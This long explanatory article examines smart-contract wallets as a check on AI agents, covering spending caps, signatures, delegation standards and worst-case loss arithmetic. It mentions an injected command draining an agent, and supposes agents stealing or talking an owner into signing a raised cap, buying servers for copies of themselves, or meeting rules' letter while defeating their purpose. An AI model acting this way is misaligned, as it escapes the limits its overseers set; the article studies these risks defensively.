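# Smart contracts as a means of human supervision of AI systems

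## How smart contracts work and what it means to supervise an AI

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets or permissions and acts on them only as its code specifies. A blockchain is a record shared by many computers that agree on each new entry, so no single computer can rewrite it. Most smart contracts handle financial business such as trading, lending and issuing tokens. Some people now propose using them to help humans supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions with tools as well as by answering.

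Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to buy computing time and data from a handful of suppliers. Many times a day, the agent compares offers and pays for one, and no employee reviews each purchase. The firm can tolerate a few bad purchases but not an empty account, so the owner wants a spending limit, say 500 dollars a day, that holds no matter what the agent reads, infers or gets wrong. Can a smart contract enforce that limit, and if so, how much of the work of supervising an AI would it do?

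Losses of this kind have already happened. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025), which argues that such access is dangerous, mentions an agent named Lobstar Wilde that sent tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. Another agent, AIxbt, sent an attacker about $100,000 in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, after the attacker injected a command. A working daily limit would have capped both the accidental loss and the theft.

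### Origins

Smart contracts predate blockchains. In *Smart Contracts* (1994), the computer scientist Nick Szabo defined a smart contract as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". In his example, someone buys a car on credit, and if they stop paying, the software returns control of the car keys to the bank. In a longer 1996 essay with the same main title, Szabo called the vending machine the primitive ancestor of smart contracts. It takes coins and dispenses the product by a simple mechanism, and it is safe to leave in a corridor as long as breaking in would cost more than the till holds. Szabo added that the word "smart" did not imply the use of artificial intelligence.

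He lacked a machine that no single party controlled. Bitcoin, which began in 2009, partly met this need. Its short scripts could require two out of three signatures before money moved. But when Ethereum's designers began work, those scripts could not keep a running total or release part of a sum, so they could not enforce a daily withdrawal limit. Ethereum added a general programming language. *Ethereum Launches* (Tual, 2015) announced Ethereum's first live release on 30 July 2015 as a "world computer" that anyone could program, and smart contracts came into general use after that.

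### One payment, step by step

The firm puts 10,000 USDC into a smart contract on Ethereum. USDC is a stablecoin, a blockchain token meant to keep the value of a currency, in this case the US dollar. The contract serves as an agent wallet, an account from which an AI agent can make payments within limits its owner has set. It accepts instructions signed with either of two private keys, which are secret numbers used to authorise blockchain transactions. The owner holds one key and the agent's software holds the other. The agent's key can only order payments to suppliers on a list, up to a total of 500 USDC a day. The agent has already spent 200 USDC today and now tries to buy a dataset for 400.

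The agent's software first writes the order as a transaction. *Transactions*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, lists a transaction's contents: the recipient's address (here the wallet contract's), any ether to send, a counter that numbers the sender's transactions, the most computation the sender will pay for, and a data field. The first bytes of the data field select a function in the contract, such as "pay", and the remaining bytes give the details, here the supplier's address and the amount, 400. The software then signs the transaction with the agent's key and broadcasts it.

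Computers on the network, called nodes, check that the signature matches the sending account and that the account can cover the fee. They reject forged orders. The documentation describes sending accounts as managed by humans, but the nodes don't check this. A valid signature proves only that somebody or something had the key, not who it was or why they wanted the payment.

The order then waits in a pool until a validator, a node that has put up money as a guarantee of honest work, includes it in a block of new entries. Ethereum picks a validator at random every twelve seconds. That validator runs the contract's code, and the other validators rerun it before they accept the block.

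The code that matters is short. *Introduction to smart contracts*, another page of the documentation, gives Szabo's vending machine as a program that sells cupcakes. Two lines beginning with the word "require" guard each sale, one for the price and one for the stock, and a similar line lets only the owner refill the machine. The firm's wallet has the same shape. It requires that the order come from the agent's key, that the supplier be on the list, and that the day's total stay under the ceiling. If *L* is the ceiling, *s* the amount spent today and *a* the new payment, the last requirement is

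*s* + *a* ≤ *L*

and after a successful payment the contract replaces *s* with *s* + *a*. Here 200 + 400 = 600, which is more than 500, so the requirement fails.

A failed requirement cancels everything the transaction has done up to that point, so no money moves and *s* stays at 200. Cyfrin Updraft's *The lifecycle of a transaction* explains that the block still includes the transaction, marked as failed, and the sender loses the fee. An owner who looks can therefore see that the agent tried to overspend.

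If the dataset had cost 250, the payment would have gone through and *s* would be 450. The network treats the block as final after roughly 13 minutes, according to Cyfrin Updraft. *Transactions* puts the cost of an attack that could change the block after that at many billions of dollars. Mistakes are permanent too, so if the agent pays 250 for a worthless dataset, no one at Ethereum can reverse the payment.

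### Why every node must get the same answer

The arrangement works only if all the nodes reach the same result. *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)*, the documentation's description of the software that runs the contracts, expresses this as a function, Y(*S*, *T*) = *S*′. An old state of the record *S* (every balance, every stored number) and a set of valid transactions *T* always produce exactly one new state *S*′, a property called determinism. If one node ran the firm's wallet and got a total of 600 while another got 450, their records would differ on whether the supplier had been paid, and there is no central authority to decide which is correct.

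At present, each node that verifies a block repeats all the computation in it. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports a plan to have nodes check a mathematical proof of the result instead. This would reduce the computation needed, but nodes would still need a single answer.

Determinism affects supervision because it prevents a smart contract from looking up outside facts. *Oracles*, a page in Ethereum's documentation, gives the example of a contract that asks a website for the current price of ether. The price changes from moment to moment, so nodes running the same code would receive different figures and could no longer agree. Outside facts can enter only as data inside a signed transaction, according to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Oracles*. The service that sends such transactions is called an oracle. It finds the fact off-chain (anywhere outside the blockchain) and writes it on-chain,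 where every node reads the same stored value. The contract acts on the oracle's report whether or not it is true.

This is also why stablecoins suit the firm's purpose. The wallet counts tokens, and 500 USDC is worth about 500 dollars, so the wallet can enforce a dollar limit without a price feed. If it held a volatile token, it would need an oracle to report the token's current price. Whatever the currency, it would still need an oracle to confirm that a dataset had been delivered and was of good quality.

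The same design makes a contract's code and data public, because anyone may run a node and a node needs both to repeat a computation. But the public code is hard to read. The blockchain stores it in compiled form, as strings of bytes, and people can read the original program only if its author publishes it. Raw transactions are no easier to read. *Smart contracts*, an introductory page in the documentation, warns of "blind signing", in which users approve a transaction without understanding what it will do. In 1994 Szabo foresaw a similar problem, which he called "smart fine print", where the software takes actions out of sight of one of the parties.

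### Agents that hold keys

How much any of this matters depends on how much an agent decides for itself. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains, sort agents by whether the user provides a question, an instruction or a goal. A conversational agent answers a question ("how much ether do I hold?") by reading the record, and cannot spend. A second kind of agent turns an instruction ("swap 1 ether for USDC") into a transaction, often with a confirmation step before executing it. A third kind takes a goal, plans a series of transactions over days or weeks, and adapts them as conditions change. The firm's purchasing agent is of this third kind, since its owner sets a goal and never sees most of the payments in advance. The survey described goal-directed agents as largely experimental in 2025.

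Payments by software have since become common, though small. In a version of *Web3 × AI Agents* with data to 1 September 2026, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted 432,913 payments through x402 on one blockchain, Base, but judged the economic volume still limited. x402 is a standard under which a website quotes a price and an agent pays it in stablecoins.

Many agents get their spending power through direct access to their users' private keys. Romandini and colleagues note that agents often need this access and that it makes them worth attacking. Whoever has the key to an ordinary account can empty it. Shen and colleagues describe the alternative as "scoped, revocable authority rather than a bare private key". In the firm's wallet, for example, the agent's key can call only one function of one contract, and the owner can cancel the key.

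A multi-signature wallet is an account that acts only when a set number of its key holders have signed, commonly three out of five or four out of seven. A firm could let its AI agent make small payments alone and require two managers to sign for anything larger. Stealing one key or persuading one manager would then not be enough to make a large payment.

### The four powers of supervision

To supervise an AI, people must be able to set limits on it, see what it does, stop it, and correct the limits when they prove wrong. The wallet helps with some of these more than others.

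Smart contracts are best at setting limits, as the refused dataset showed. But a limit only caps the damage. An agent that bought 500 USDC worth of junk from an approved supplier every day would waste 182,500 USDC in a year without failing a check. Someone has to notice the waste, so supervision also requires seeing what the agent does. The blockchain gives the owner a complete list of payments, with dates, amounts and recipients, that the agent cannot edit. The list does not include the agent's reasons or anything the agent did off-chain.

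The owner can stop the agent's payments by cancelling its key, withdrawing the remaining money, or using a pause function (code that lets a named key holder stop a contract from acting). None of these steps recovers money already spent or switches off the model, which runs on ordinary servers and may be able to do other things there.

Correction is the awkward part of supervising an AI with a smart contract, because the contract's code does not change after its author puts it on the blockchain. The author has to provide for correction beforehand, either by storing the ceiling as a number that the owner's key can alter or by making the contract upgradeable, so that it can switch to replacement code. Anyone who gets hold of the owner's key can use either provision to remove the ceiling.

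Smart contracts are an awkward fit for supervision because they were designed for a different purpose. In 1996 Szabo listed four aims of contract design: the parties should be able to observe each other's performance, they should be able to prove it to an arbitrator, outsiders should have no more knowledge or control than the contract requires, and the terms should enforce themselves as far as possible. Observation and enforcement roughly correspond to seeing and setting limits, but none of the aims covers stopping or correcting. Two strangers who sign a contract want assurance that neither can back out, whereas a supervisor needs to be able to change her mind. Szabo did see part of the difficulty, which is that stopping a machine at the wrong moment can itself do harm. He wrote in 1994 that his car loan example would need exceptions, since it would be "rude" to disable the car while it was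 doing 75 on the freeway.

### Limits outside the model

A cheaper option for the firm is to tell the agent not to spend more than 500 dollars a day, which will work most of the time. But this is a different kind of safeguard, because the model receives the rule as text, in the same stream as the invoices, emails and web pages the agent reads while it works, and all of that text shapes what the model does next. No separate component checks the day's total against the limit unless a developer adds one. Training gives the model a strong tendency to obey, but not a guarantee that it always will. If a model broke the rule in one payment out of 10,000 and made 1,000 payments a day, its owner should expect a breach about every ten days, even if nobody tried to cause one.

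Marino and Juels distinguish three ways AI can cause harm. It may err because of a false belief, a misused tool or a software bug. Bad actors may control or attack it. Or it may be misaligned, meaning it pursues something other than what its makers intended, such as a shortcut that satisfies the letter of its goal. A written instruction is vulnerable to all three, but the requirement *s* + *a* ≤ *L* gives the same answer in each case because its only inputs are numbers. The code does not read the data field, so if the agent argued for an exception there, it would have no effect.

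A bank's spending cap is also outside the model, so smart contracts are not the only way to get this advantage. On a blockchain, however, the rule is open to inspection, and no bank or software company can quietly change it unless the code gives one of them a key.

Both kinds of cap work only if the agent has no other way to reach the money. If the firm leaves its main account's key with the agent for convenience, the 500-dollar wallet no longer limits what the agent can spend. If the owner's key sits in a file on a server that the agent can read, the agent, or an attacker who has taken it over, can sign as the owner and raise the cap. Every node on the network will accept the signature and carry out the order.

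## The argument that code can set limits an AI cannot cross

The firm's wallet is a small case of a larger claim, that people could give an AI control over important things and still hold it within limits, because the limits would be in code that the AI could not break. Sergey Nazarov made this claim to the AI researcher Lex Fridman in May 2021, in episode 181 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Nazarov co-founded Chainlink, which sells oracle services to smart contracts, so he stood to gain from wider use of smart contracts. He also told Fridman that he was not an expert on AI and that his ideas about it might be naive.

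Nazarov described the problem as one of trust. People may fear what an AI could do yet still want it to run part of their lives. He imagined an AI in charge of shipping, or of something in defence or finance, that kept producing ideas nobody would have had in a hundred years. Its owners would want the ideas but be uneasy about its power. He proposed building private keys and blockchain rules into the arrangement to create "the conditions beyond which an AI could never act". In Fridman's summary, "smart contracts actually provide a mechanism for human supervision of AI systems". Chainlink Today, an outlet affiliated with the company, reports in *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence And Solving Trust Issues With Blockchain And Smart Contracts* that Nazarov replied that the question was whether the encryption would hold up, not whether the AI was smarter than us.

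The need for a valid digital signature on each order would stop the AI. "Encryption" is a loose word for this, because encryption hides a message and the firm's payments are public.

### The argument in premises

Nazarov made his case in conversation and left its steps loose. A tighter version runs as follows.

1. The act requires a signature or permission that a smart contract controls.
2. The contract grants it only under stated conditions.
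3. The AI can neither forge a signature nor change the contract.
4. So the AI cannot perform the act outside those conditions.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Suppose the firm's agent took 600 USDC out of the wallet in one day, although the limit was 500. Under the first premise, money can leave only if the contract permits it, and under the second, the contract as written never permits more than 500 a day on the agent's key. The agent must therefore have signed with someone else's key, such as the owner's, or altered the code, and the third premise rules out both.

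The first premise matters most because it determines which actions the conclusion covers. It is true of tokens by construction, because a token is only an entry in the shared record and only a valid transaction can change that entry. For the premise to hold in Nazarov's shipping and defence examples, somebody would first have to build a crane or a missile launcher that stays off until the blockchain shows a permission, and then make sure nothing else can turn it on. Many things an AI can do, such as writing an email or running a program on a server, need no signature.

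The second premise holds only if the code does what its author meant and the contract can read the relevant facts. Nazarov himself gave an example of the second condition, telling Fridman that no contract could settle whether somebody had painted a house the right shade of blue unless someone set up a source of data about it, perhaps a drone with a colour sensor.

Nazarov and Fridman spent most of their time on the third premise, which has better evidence than the other two. The premise has two parts, one about signatures and the other about changing the contract. An AI could change the contract only if the contract's code allowed it or if the AI rewrote the blockchain's finalised record, at enormous cost.

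### Why the AI's intelligence is not supposed to matter

Most supervision gets harder as the AI gets better. A manager who approves an agent's plans has to understand them, and they may eventually become too long or strange for her to judge. The argument for code is that a spending limit in a smart contract avoids this problem, because the wallet applies the same check to a simple script as to the most capable model. The owner can know the most an agent can spend without following its reasoning, and she can replace it with a far stronger model without changing the wallet.

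In *How Blockchains Increase Artificial Responsibility*, the legal scholar Adam Kolber (2018) likewise wrote that "control and intelligence are not the same thing" and that people's real fear is giving machines control over important matters. He meant this as a warning about blockchains, however, since they are another way to hand control to a machine.

Some supporters are drawn to smart contracts partly because code would bind AI companies as well as their models. *The Safety Net Is Fraying*, from the cryptocurrency newsletter Bankless, expresses little faith that companies will leave their own guardrails in place, and prefers cryptography because it is less flexible. That inflexibility would make it harder for a company to quietly loosen a rule, but also harder to correct a rule that was wrong to begin with.

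An agent's intelligence still matters in two ways. First, a more intelligent agent will find more uses, good and bad, for the money it is allowed to spend. If the list of approved suppliers includes a cloud-computing marketplace, the agent can spend its 500 USDC a day on anything sold there, including servers to run more copies of itself, and every payment will satisfy the contract. Second, greater intelligence might help an agent solve the mathematical problem of forging a signature or find a practical way to steal a key, and either would make the third premise false.

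### How hard it is to forge a signature

The private key of an ordinary Ethereum account is a whole number *k* between 1 and roughly 2^256. The account's software uses it to compute a public key *K*:

*K* = *k* · *G*

*G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. *k* · *G* means *G* added to itself *k* times. Software can compute *K* from *k* quickly because repeated doubling reduces the work to a few hundred additions. Recovering *k* from *K* is called the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has found a comparably quick way to do it.

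The software signs a payment by combining *k* with the details of the order. The nodes can check the signature against *K* without learning *k*. If someone intercepts a signed order for 250 USDC and changes it to 2,500, the signature no longer matches and the nodes reject the order. An attacker who starts with only public information therefore has to find *k* to sign her own orders.

The best general method known for ordinary computers takes about 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) steps, the square root of the number of possible keys. A billion machines, each doing a trillion steps a second, would need about 11 billion years. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, also puts the time for today's computers at billions of years. On ordinary hardware, an AI's intelligence would help only if it found a better method, and nobody has proved that none exists. Nazarov allowed for this by assuming that breaking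 encryption was not the AI's speciality.

Quantum computers would offer a better method. They compute with qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and a large enough one could run Shor's algorithm to work out *k* from *K*. In March 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced that Google researchers had found this would take fewer qubits and operations than experts had realised. SecurityWeek reports that the attack needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits, each of which combines many error-prone physical qubits into one reliable unit. This would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits in total, compared with an earlier estimate of about 10 million.

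No such machine exists. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* puts the running time at 18 minutes or less on a 500,000-qubit computer, but Google's best processor, Willow, has 105 physical qubits, nearly 5,000 times too few. The researchers warned against using that gap to estimate the time remaining, because progress comes from overcoming barriers to scaling and may arrive in jumps.

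The twenty-fold saving counts against the claim that intelligence doesn't matter. Google's researchers achieved it by designing better circuits for the attack, not by building a bigger machine, and an AI that was good at research might do the same kind of work.

If a large quantum computer were built, the main risk to the firm would be to the owner's key. An Ethereum address is a digest of the public key, so an ordinary account does not reveal the key itself, *K*, until it first signs a transaction. Once the owner had signed one change to the ceiling, an attacker with the computer could work out her private key and raise the ceiling. The remedy is to move to signatures based on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. ForkLog lists quantum resistance "without delay" among the goals for Ethereum, along with abandoning the standard signature scheme described here. Owners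 would have to switch before attackers had such a computer, and a contract with an old key written permanently into its code might be unable to switch.

### Stealing a key is easier than breaking one

An attacker can steal a private key without solving the equation that protects it. The key is only 32 bytes long, and anyone who can read the file that holds it can copy it instantly. Signatures made with the stolen key are mathematically valid, so the nodes accept them like any others.

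A general method for breaking signatures would expose every account that used the scheme, while the theft of a key exposes only one. Cryptographers around the world watch for signs of such a method, but a key's owner may not notice a theft until the money moves. An AI could try to steal the key by finding a flaw in the owner's computer, or it could persuade the owner to sign instead. A message such as "Raise today's ceiling to 5,000 because the supplier's discount ends at noon" might be enough if the AI had been right the last forty times.

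The third premise therefore needs to be that the AI can neither forge a signature nor *obtain* one by theft or persuasion. The argument is still valid with this change, but it no longer holds regardless of how clever the AI is, because an AI that is better at hacking or persuasion is more likely to get a signature. The firm can sensibly keep the owner's key on a device that the agent can't reach, or require several managers to sign. But these precautions depend on ordinary security and people's judgment, and nobody can quantify the strength of either with a figure like 2^128.

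After more than 2,600 technology leaders petitioned for a pause in AI development in 2023, Nazarov wrote that the chance to slow it down had probably gone and that the question was how to make parts of society "AI resistant". His answer, in Chainlink Today's *Sergey Nazarov Shares Vision For AI Resistant Society On Bloomberg Crypto*, is consensus among many computers, which guards against single points of failure. Consensus protects the record because an AI that took over one node could not change the others. But a wallet whose limits depend on a single owner's key still has a single point of failure, however many computers keep the record.

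### Earlier versions of the idea

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested something similar before Ethereum launched. He expected software to drive cars, start businesses and run markets, and he wanted it to obey the rules of the road, securities law and the tax code. In *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2014) called smart contracts "a natural way to impose legal and safety constraints" on such systems. He offered no mechanism and said many new ideas were still needed.

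In July 2016 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued that AI safety and blockchain design might have something to teach each other, because both try to regulate a complex and clever system with a simple one that is hard to change once it exists. In his rough comparison, AI safety concerns agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, while blockchain design concerns agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150. The simple system in a blockchain is its own code, and the clever agents are the people who would cheat it if they could.

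Buterin's claim was weaker than Nazarov's, and he did not propose placing an AI under a smart contract. He thought it impossible to prove in general that a program is honest, but possible to prove narrower things about code. For example, people could prove that a certain action can never happen in less than seven days, or that a vote by appointed guardians will block it for 48 hours. These guarantees fit the argument's premises well because they concern only what the code permits, not the agent's motives.

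Buterin's essay also gives a good reason for caution. An AI told to cure cancer might conclude that the surest way was to kill everyone, and if someone forbade that, it might freeze them all instead. Each added prohibition leaves other ways to follow the wording while defeating its purpose, and a more intelligent agent will find more of them. The premises guarantee that an AI stays within the conditions as written, not that it does what their author intended. Buterin is still interested in protection without a central authority, and his essay *d/acc* (2025) calls for technologies that favour defence over attack and do not rely on giving central authorities more power.

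Kristen Carlson, a researcher in a neurosurgery department at Harvard Medical School, made the most ambitious version of this argument. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) proposed eleven "axioms", or design rules, for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. Carlson used "AGI" to mean AI that exceeds human abilities. Most of the rules use a blockchain to store the AI's ethics where nobody can alter them, to verify identities or to record which components an AI has used. The journal version (2019) added a twelfth rule, on game theory.

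Carlson proposed smart contracts mainly because an AI that could improve itself might produce new generations fractions of a second apart, too fast for a person to step in. Each generation would need a licence from the one before it to use key components, such as certain algorithms or the system that controls its behaviour. Smart contracts would grant the licence only if the new generation met the previous one's standards. Each component could refuse to start, or shut itself down, if a party to the contract detected a breach. Carlson compared this with the checkpoints in a dividing cell, which block the next stage until the cell passes its tests. To prevent one rogue AI from approving its own successor, many AIs, perhaps 500, would have to agree before the next generation could unlock the components.

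This design depends heavily on the first premise. A licence on a blockchain restrains an AI only if the component will not run without it. An AI that has a usable copy of an algorithm can run it on any machine that doesn't check for a licence. Carlson acknowledged some limits of this kind, writing that certain dangers would have no solution if the means were already available. Carlson also conceded in the preprint that an AI might gain unlimited control of resources through ordinary market transactions, by convincing enough people that they would benefit. Each of those transactions would carry a valid signature. Carlson's later paper, *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, still described methods for proving AGI safe as lacking, and turned to proofs that establish safety only with high probability.

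Carlson also suggests that smart contracts could keep AI aligned with human values as it develops, without people intervening. Humans would license AI technology first to one another and then to AGIs, and eventually the AGIs would license it among themselves. From then on, the AGIs would decide whether their successors were safe, and the people who wrote the first contracts would have no vote.

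## How spending limits are built into an AI agent's wallet

A developer can build the firm's wallet today from published code, whereas Carlson's licences have only been proposed. The wallet needs several parts, because a daily spending cap doesn't restrict who receives the money or who can raise the cap.

### The parts

The agent's separate key, which can only order payments, should also expire on a set date. Firms forget about old software, and an expired key is useless to anyone who finds it on a retired server.

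A cap on each payment limits the cost of a single mistake, such as Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 tip. But an agent can repeat a payment, so the wallet still needs the cap on the day's total. Airre and Lijour's *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents* applies the same kind of check to other periods, such as a month.

An allowlist, which limits the recipients a wallet may pay, is easy to get wrong. USDC is a smart contract, so the wallet pays a supplier by calling that contract and passing it the supplier's address. MetaMask's *Caveats reference*, part of the documentation for a popular Ethereum wallet, describes one check on which contract an agent may call and another on which function. An owner who permitted USDC transfers using only those two checks would let the agent send USDC to anybody. She also needs to check the address passed in the call. MetaMask has a check for such values,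 but recommends it only for those of fixed length, such as addresses, because checking longer or variable ones is "tedious and error-prone".

For payments above the cap, the wallet can also require a person's signature. Airre and Lijour do this by splitting the key into shares. If software holds *a* shares, a signature takes *a* + 1, so the software can't sign alone. But some of the remaining shares are stored in backup hardware. If the software holds two shares, the third could come from the person or from a backup, so people have to guard the backups too. The person's signature also adds little protection if they sign without checking the payment.

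A time delay on changes protects the limits themselves. If a higher cap takes 48 hours to take effect, the firm has two days to notice the change and cancel it. The delay should cover every change that loosens control, including adding a new supplier or giving the agent a new key. It should also cover withdrawals to new addresses, because otherwise a thief with the owner's key could withdraw the whole balance immediately without raising the cap.

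A pause function, by contrast, should work immediately. The firm can safely let several employees use it, since the worst any of them can do with it is delay purchases.

### The standards behind them

ERC-4337, a standard for Ethereum wallets, lets a smart contract serve as the account, so the contract's code determines which orders are valid. According to Ethereum's specification, the agent's software sends its order to a bundler, a node that packs such orders into ordinary transactions. A shared contract, the EntryPoint, then calls the wallet first to validate the order and then to carry it out. The wallet can require several signatures and set a start and end time for its approval.

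A developer can put the spending checks in either the validation step or the execution step, and the choice affects what the owner can see. If an order fails validation, bundlers must reject it, so the attempt never reaches the blockchain. If it fails during execution, the blockchain records the failed order and the wallet pays a fee. Putting the caps in the execution step is therefore better for an owner who wants to know how often her agent tries to overspend.

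The ERC-4337 standard is now final. In the retrospective *ERC-4337*, Lee (2026), a developer who spent years building on the standard, counts about 1.22 billion orders from 62.9 million accounts. That is good evidence that the standard works, but not that spending limits do, because most of the traffic used it to let apps pay their users' fees. Lee calls temporary keys with narrow rights a success where an app had an obvious repeated task for them, but lists fine-grained permissions among the features that still lack a product. The standard still does not cover how a wallet describes and combines permissions.

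*ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard way for one account to delegate limited authority to another. The agent sends its order and its proof of authority to a contract called a delegation manager, which checks the proof and then calls the owner's account. Ethereum's more recent text of the proposal lists bounded permissions for AI agents among the uses. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) covers the earlier step, in which an app asks a wallet for a permission and the user approves or refuses it. The newer *ERC-8226* (Rossi, Lo Buglio and colleagues, 2026) is for agents that handle regulated assets such as tokenised securities. All three proposals were still drafts in April 2026.

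MetaMask already supports ERC-7715 requests, although the standard isn't final, and its *Get granted permissions* shows a request for a periodic token allowance. MetaMask limits delegations with small contracts called caveat enforcers, each of which checks one condition. These limits are optional. MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers* warns that a delegation without any has "infinite and unbounded authority", so an owner who forgets to attach them gives the agent full control of the account.

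Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* describes a simpler contract as an alternative to limits that Coinbase checks off-chain. The contract is live on Ethereum and five other networks. The account's owner sets who can spend, which token, how much and over what period, and can revoke the permission later. The documentation lists spending by agents as one use. The permission has no field for permitted recipients, so the firm would have to add its allowlist some other way.

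An owner can also add a spending limit to an ordinary account using EIP-7702, which Ethereum introduced in its Pectra upgrade. Shen and colleagues explain that EIP-7702 lets an ordinary account temporarily adopt a contract's code. The account's original private key still has full control, whatever the code requires, so the limit does not restrain an agent that has that key.

### The firm's wallet in code

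Suppose the wallet holds 10,000 USDC and the firm settles on caps of 100 a payment and 500 a calendar day, an allowlist, and a 48-hour delay on changes. In outline the contract looks like this:

```
pay(supplier, amount)
    require signer is agentKey and now < expiry
    require not paused
    require supplier is on allowlist
    require amount <= 100
    today = whole days since 1 January 1970
    if today > day: set day = today and spent = 0
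    require spent + amount <= 500
    spent = spent + amount
    transfer amount USDC to supplier

orderChange(change)
    require signer is ownerKey
    readyAt[change] = now + 48 hours

makeChange(change)
    require signer is ownerKey
    require readyAt[change] is set and now >= readyAt[change]
    apply change and clear readyAt[change]

cancelChange(change)
    require signer is ownerKey or guardKey
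    clear readyAt[change]

pause()
    require signer is ownerKey or guardKey
    paused = true
```

An employee holds the guard key, which can pause the wallet but not restart it. Restarting counts as a change, so a pause lasts at least two days. This delay is a drawback, and some firms would prefer to let two managers restart the wallet sooner.

If the agent orders a payment of 150 to a listed supplier, the fourth requirement fails and no money moves. If it attempts nine payments of 60 in one day, the first eight succeed and bring *spent* to 480. The ninth fails because it would bring *spent* to 540, but the agent could still spend the remaining 20. A payment of any size to an unlisted address fails.

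But if the agent pays a listed supplier 60 for a dataset the firm already owns, the payment goes through, because none of the requirements covers what the firm gets for its money.

The code resets the spending counter at midnight UTC. For a firm in New York, that is early evening, after most of its staff have gone home. MetaMask's version lets the owner avoid this by choosing when the first period starts.

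### The most the firm can lose before anyone notices

Useless purchases continue until a person stops them. Let *T* be the time from the first bad payment until somebody pauses the wallet, *C* the cap (here 500), *W* the length of the window it covers (here 24 hours), and *B* the balance (here 10,000).

The agent can spend at most *C* in each window, so the question is how many windows a stretch of time *T* can touch. The first bad payment may come just before a window ends. That window still counts in full, because the agent may not have spent anything earlier in the day. Almost all of *T* then remains, and it can reach into ⌈*T*/*W*⌉ more windows, where the brackets mean "rounded up". The agent can't spend more than the wallet holds, so

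loss ≤ min( *B*, *C* × (⌈*T*/*W*⌉ + 1) )

If the firm takes 36 hours to react, *T*/*W* is 1.5, which rounds up to 2, and the worst loss is 500 × 3 = 1,500 USDC. For example, an attacker takes over the agent at 11 p.m. on Monday and spends 500 before midnight, 500 on Tuesday, and another 500 just after midnight on Wednesday. The firm pauses the wallet at 11 a.m. on Wednesday, 36 hours after the first payment. If the attacker had started at 9 a.m. on Monday, the firm would have paused the wallet on Tuesday evening and lost 1,000.

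A rolling window removes this advantage. The contract adds up all payments from the previous 24 hours and rejects any new payment that would bring the total above 500. A 36-hour period fits within two such windows, so the most that can be lost in that time is 1,000.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Worst loss with a calendar-day cap | Worst loss with a rolling 24-hour cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 500 |
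| 36 hours | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 7 days | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 30 days | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The one-hour row may surprise an owner who thinks of her limit as 500 a day, because an agent can spend 1,000 in a few minutes around midnight.

Rolling windows cost more to run because the contract has to store the time and amount of each recent payment instead of one running total. MetaMask's periodic cap is a fixed window that resets at the start of each period, and any unused allowance lapses. Coinbase's documentation uses the phrase "rolling windows" for its period setting, but Base describes the same field as a duration after which the used allowance resets, so it is also a fixed window. An owner relying on either product should therefore plan for 1,500 rather than 1,000.

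MetaMask also has a streaming cap, which releases tokens second by second up to a maximum. Unlike with a daily limit, unspent tokens accumulate. At a rate of 500 a day, an agent that bought nothing for ten days could spend 5,000 at once, so this cap is a poor choice for an agent that goes long periods without spending.

Shorter windows are a cheaper way to reduce the worst possible loss. A cap of 125 every six hours still allows 500 a day, and limits the loss over 36 hours to 125 × 7 = 875. Shorter windows are less flexible, though, since an agent with good reason to spend 300 in one morning would have to wait.

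The cap on single payments doesn't appear in the formula, but it means an attacker needs at least fifteen payments to take 1,500, and fifteen unusual payments are easier to spot than three.

### What the bound assumes

The formula holds only if the caps cover everything of value that the agent's key can move. MetaMask's basic periodic cap applies to a single token, so if the wallet also held ether and the key could send it, the agent could spend that ether without limit. An agent can also use up the money set aside for fees by repeatedly ordering payments that fail, though this is a smaller risk. Approvals are more dangerous because many tokens let an account approve somebody else to draw on its balance later, and the approval itself moves no money. Airre and Lijour name broad standing approvals as an avoidable risk for agents' payments. The outline above avoids this risk because the agent's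 key can only call `pay`.

*B* has to include any money the firm adds before it notices the loss. If software tops the wallet up to 10,000 every night, the balance doesn't limit the total loss.

The limits must also stay the same during *T*, which depends on the 48-hour delay. Suppose a thief also has the owner's key and orders a higher cap at the moment of the first bad payment. The change takes effect only after 48 hours. If the firm reacts within 36 hours, the bound of 1,500 still holds, but if it takes three days, it could lose everything because the higher cap applies from the third day. The delay should therefore be longer than the time the firm realistically needs to notice trouble, including over holidays.

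Finally, the code has to be correct, and users usually rely on specialists to check it. *Metamask Delegation Framework April 2025* (Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze, 2025) reports on an audit that focused on a new enforcer for periodic caps on several tokens, the latest in a series of reviews of MetaMask's delegation code. Users also depend on the wallet software that creates the permission. Ethereum's ERC-7715 leaves enforcement to each wallet and states that users must ultimately trust the wallet's makers to have built it correctly.

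### Ten agents

If the firm runs ten such agents, each with its own wallet and the same limits, the worst loss over 36 hours is 15,000 USDC. That would require all ten to fail at once, which could happen if they run the same model and read the same suppliers' pages, because one malicious page could take over all of them in an afternoon. Airre and Lijour add a penalty to their risk model for tasks that share a stablecoin, because a fall in its value would affect all of them together. A similar penalty should apply to agents that share a model.

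Putting the ten agents on a single 10,000 USDC wallet, each with its own daily cap of 500, would be little better. Together they could spend 5,000 a day and, in the worst case, empty the wallet well within 36 hours. A shared daily cap of 500 would bring the worst loss back to 1,500, but one busy or faulty agent could then use up the whole cap and leave the other nine unable to buy anything that day. A sensible compromise is a small cap for each agent and a larger one for the group, with the group's cap limiting the worst loss.

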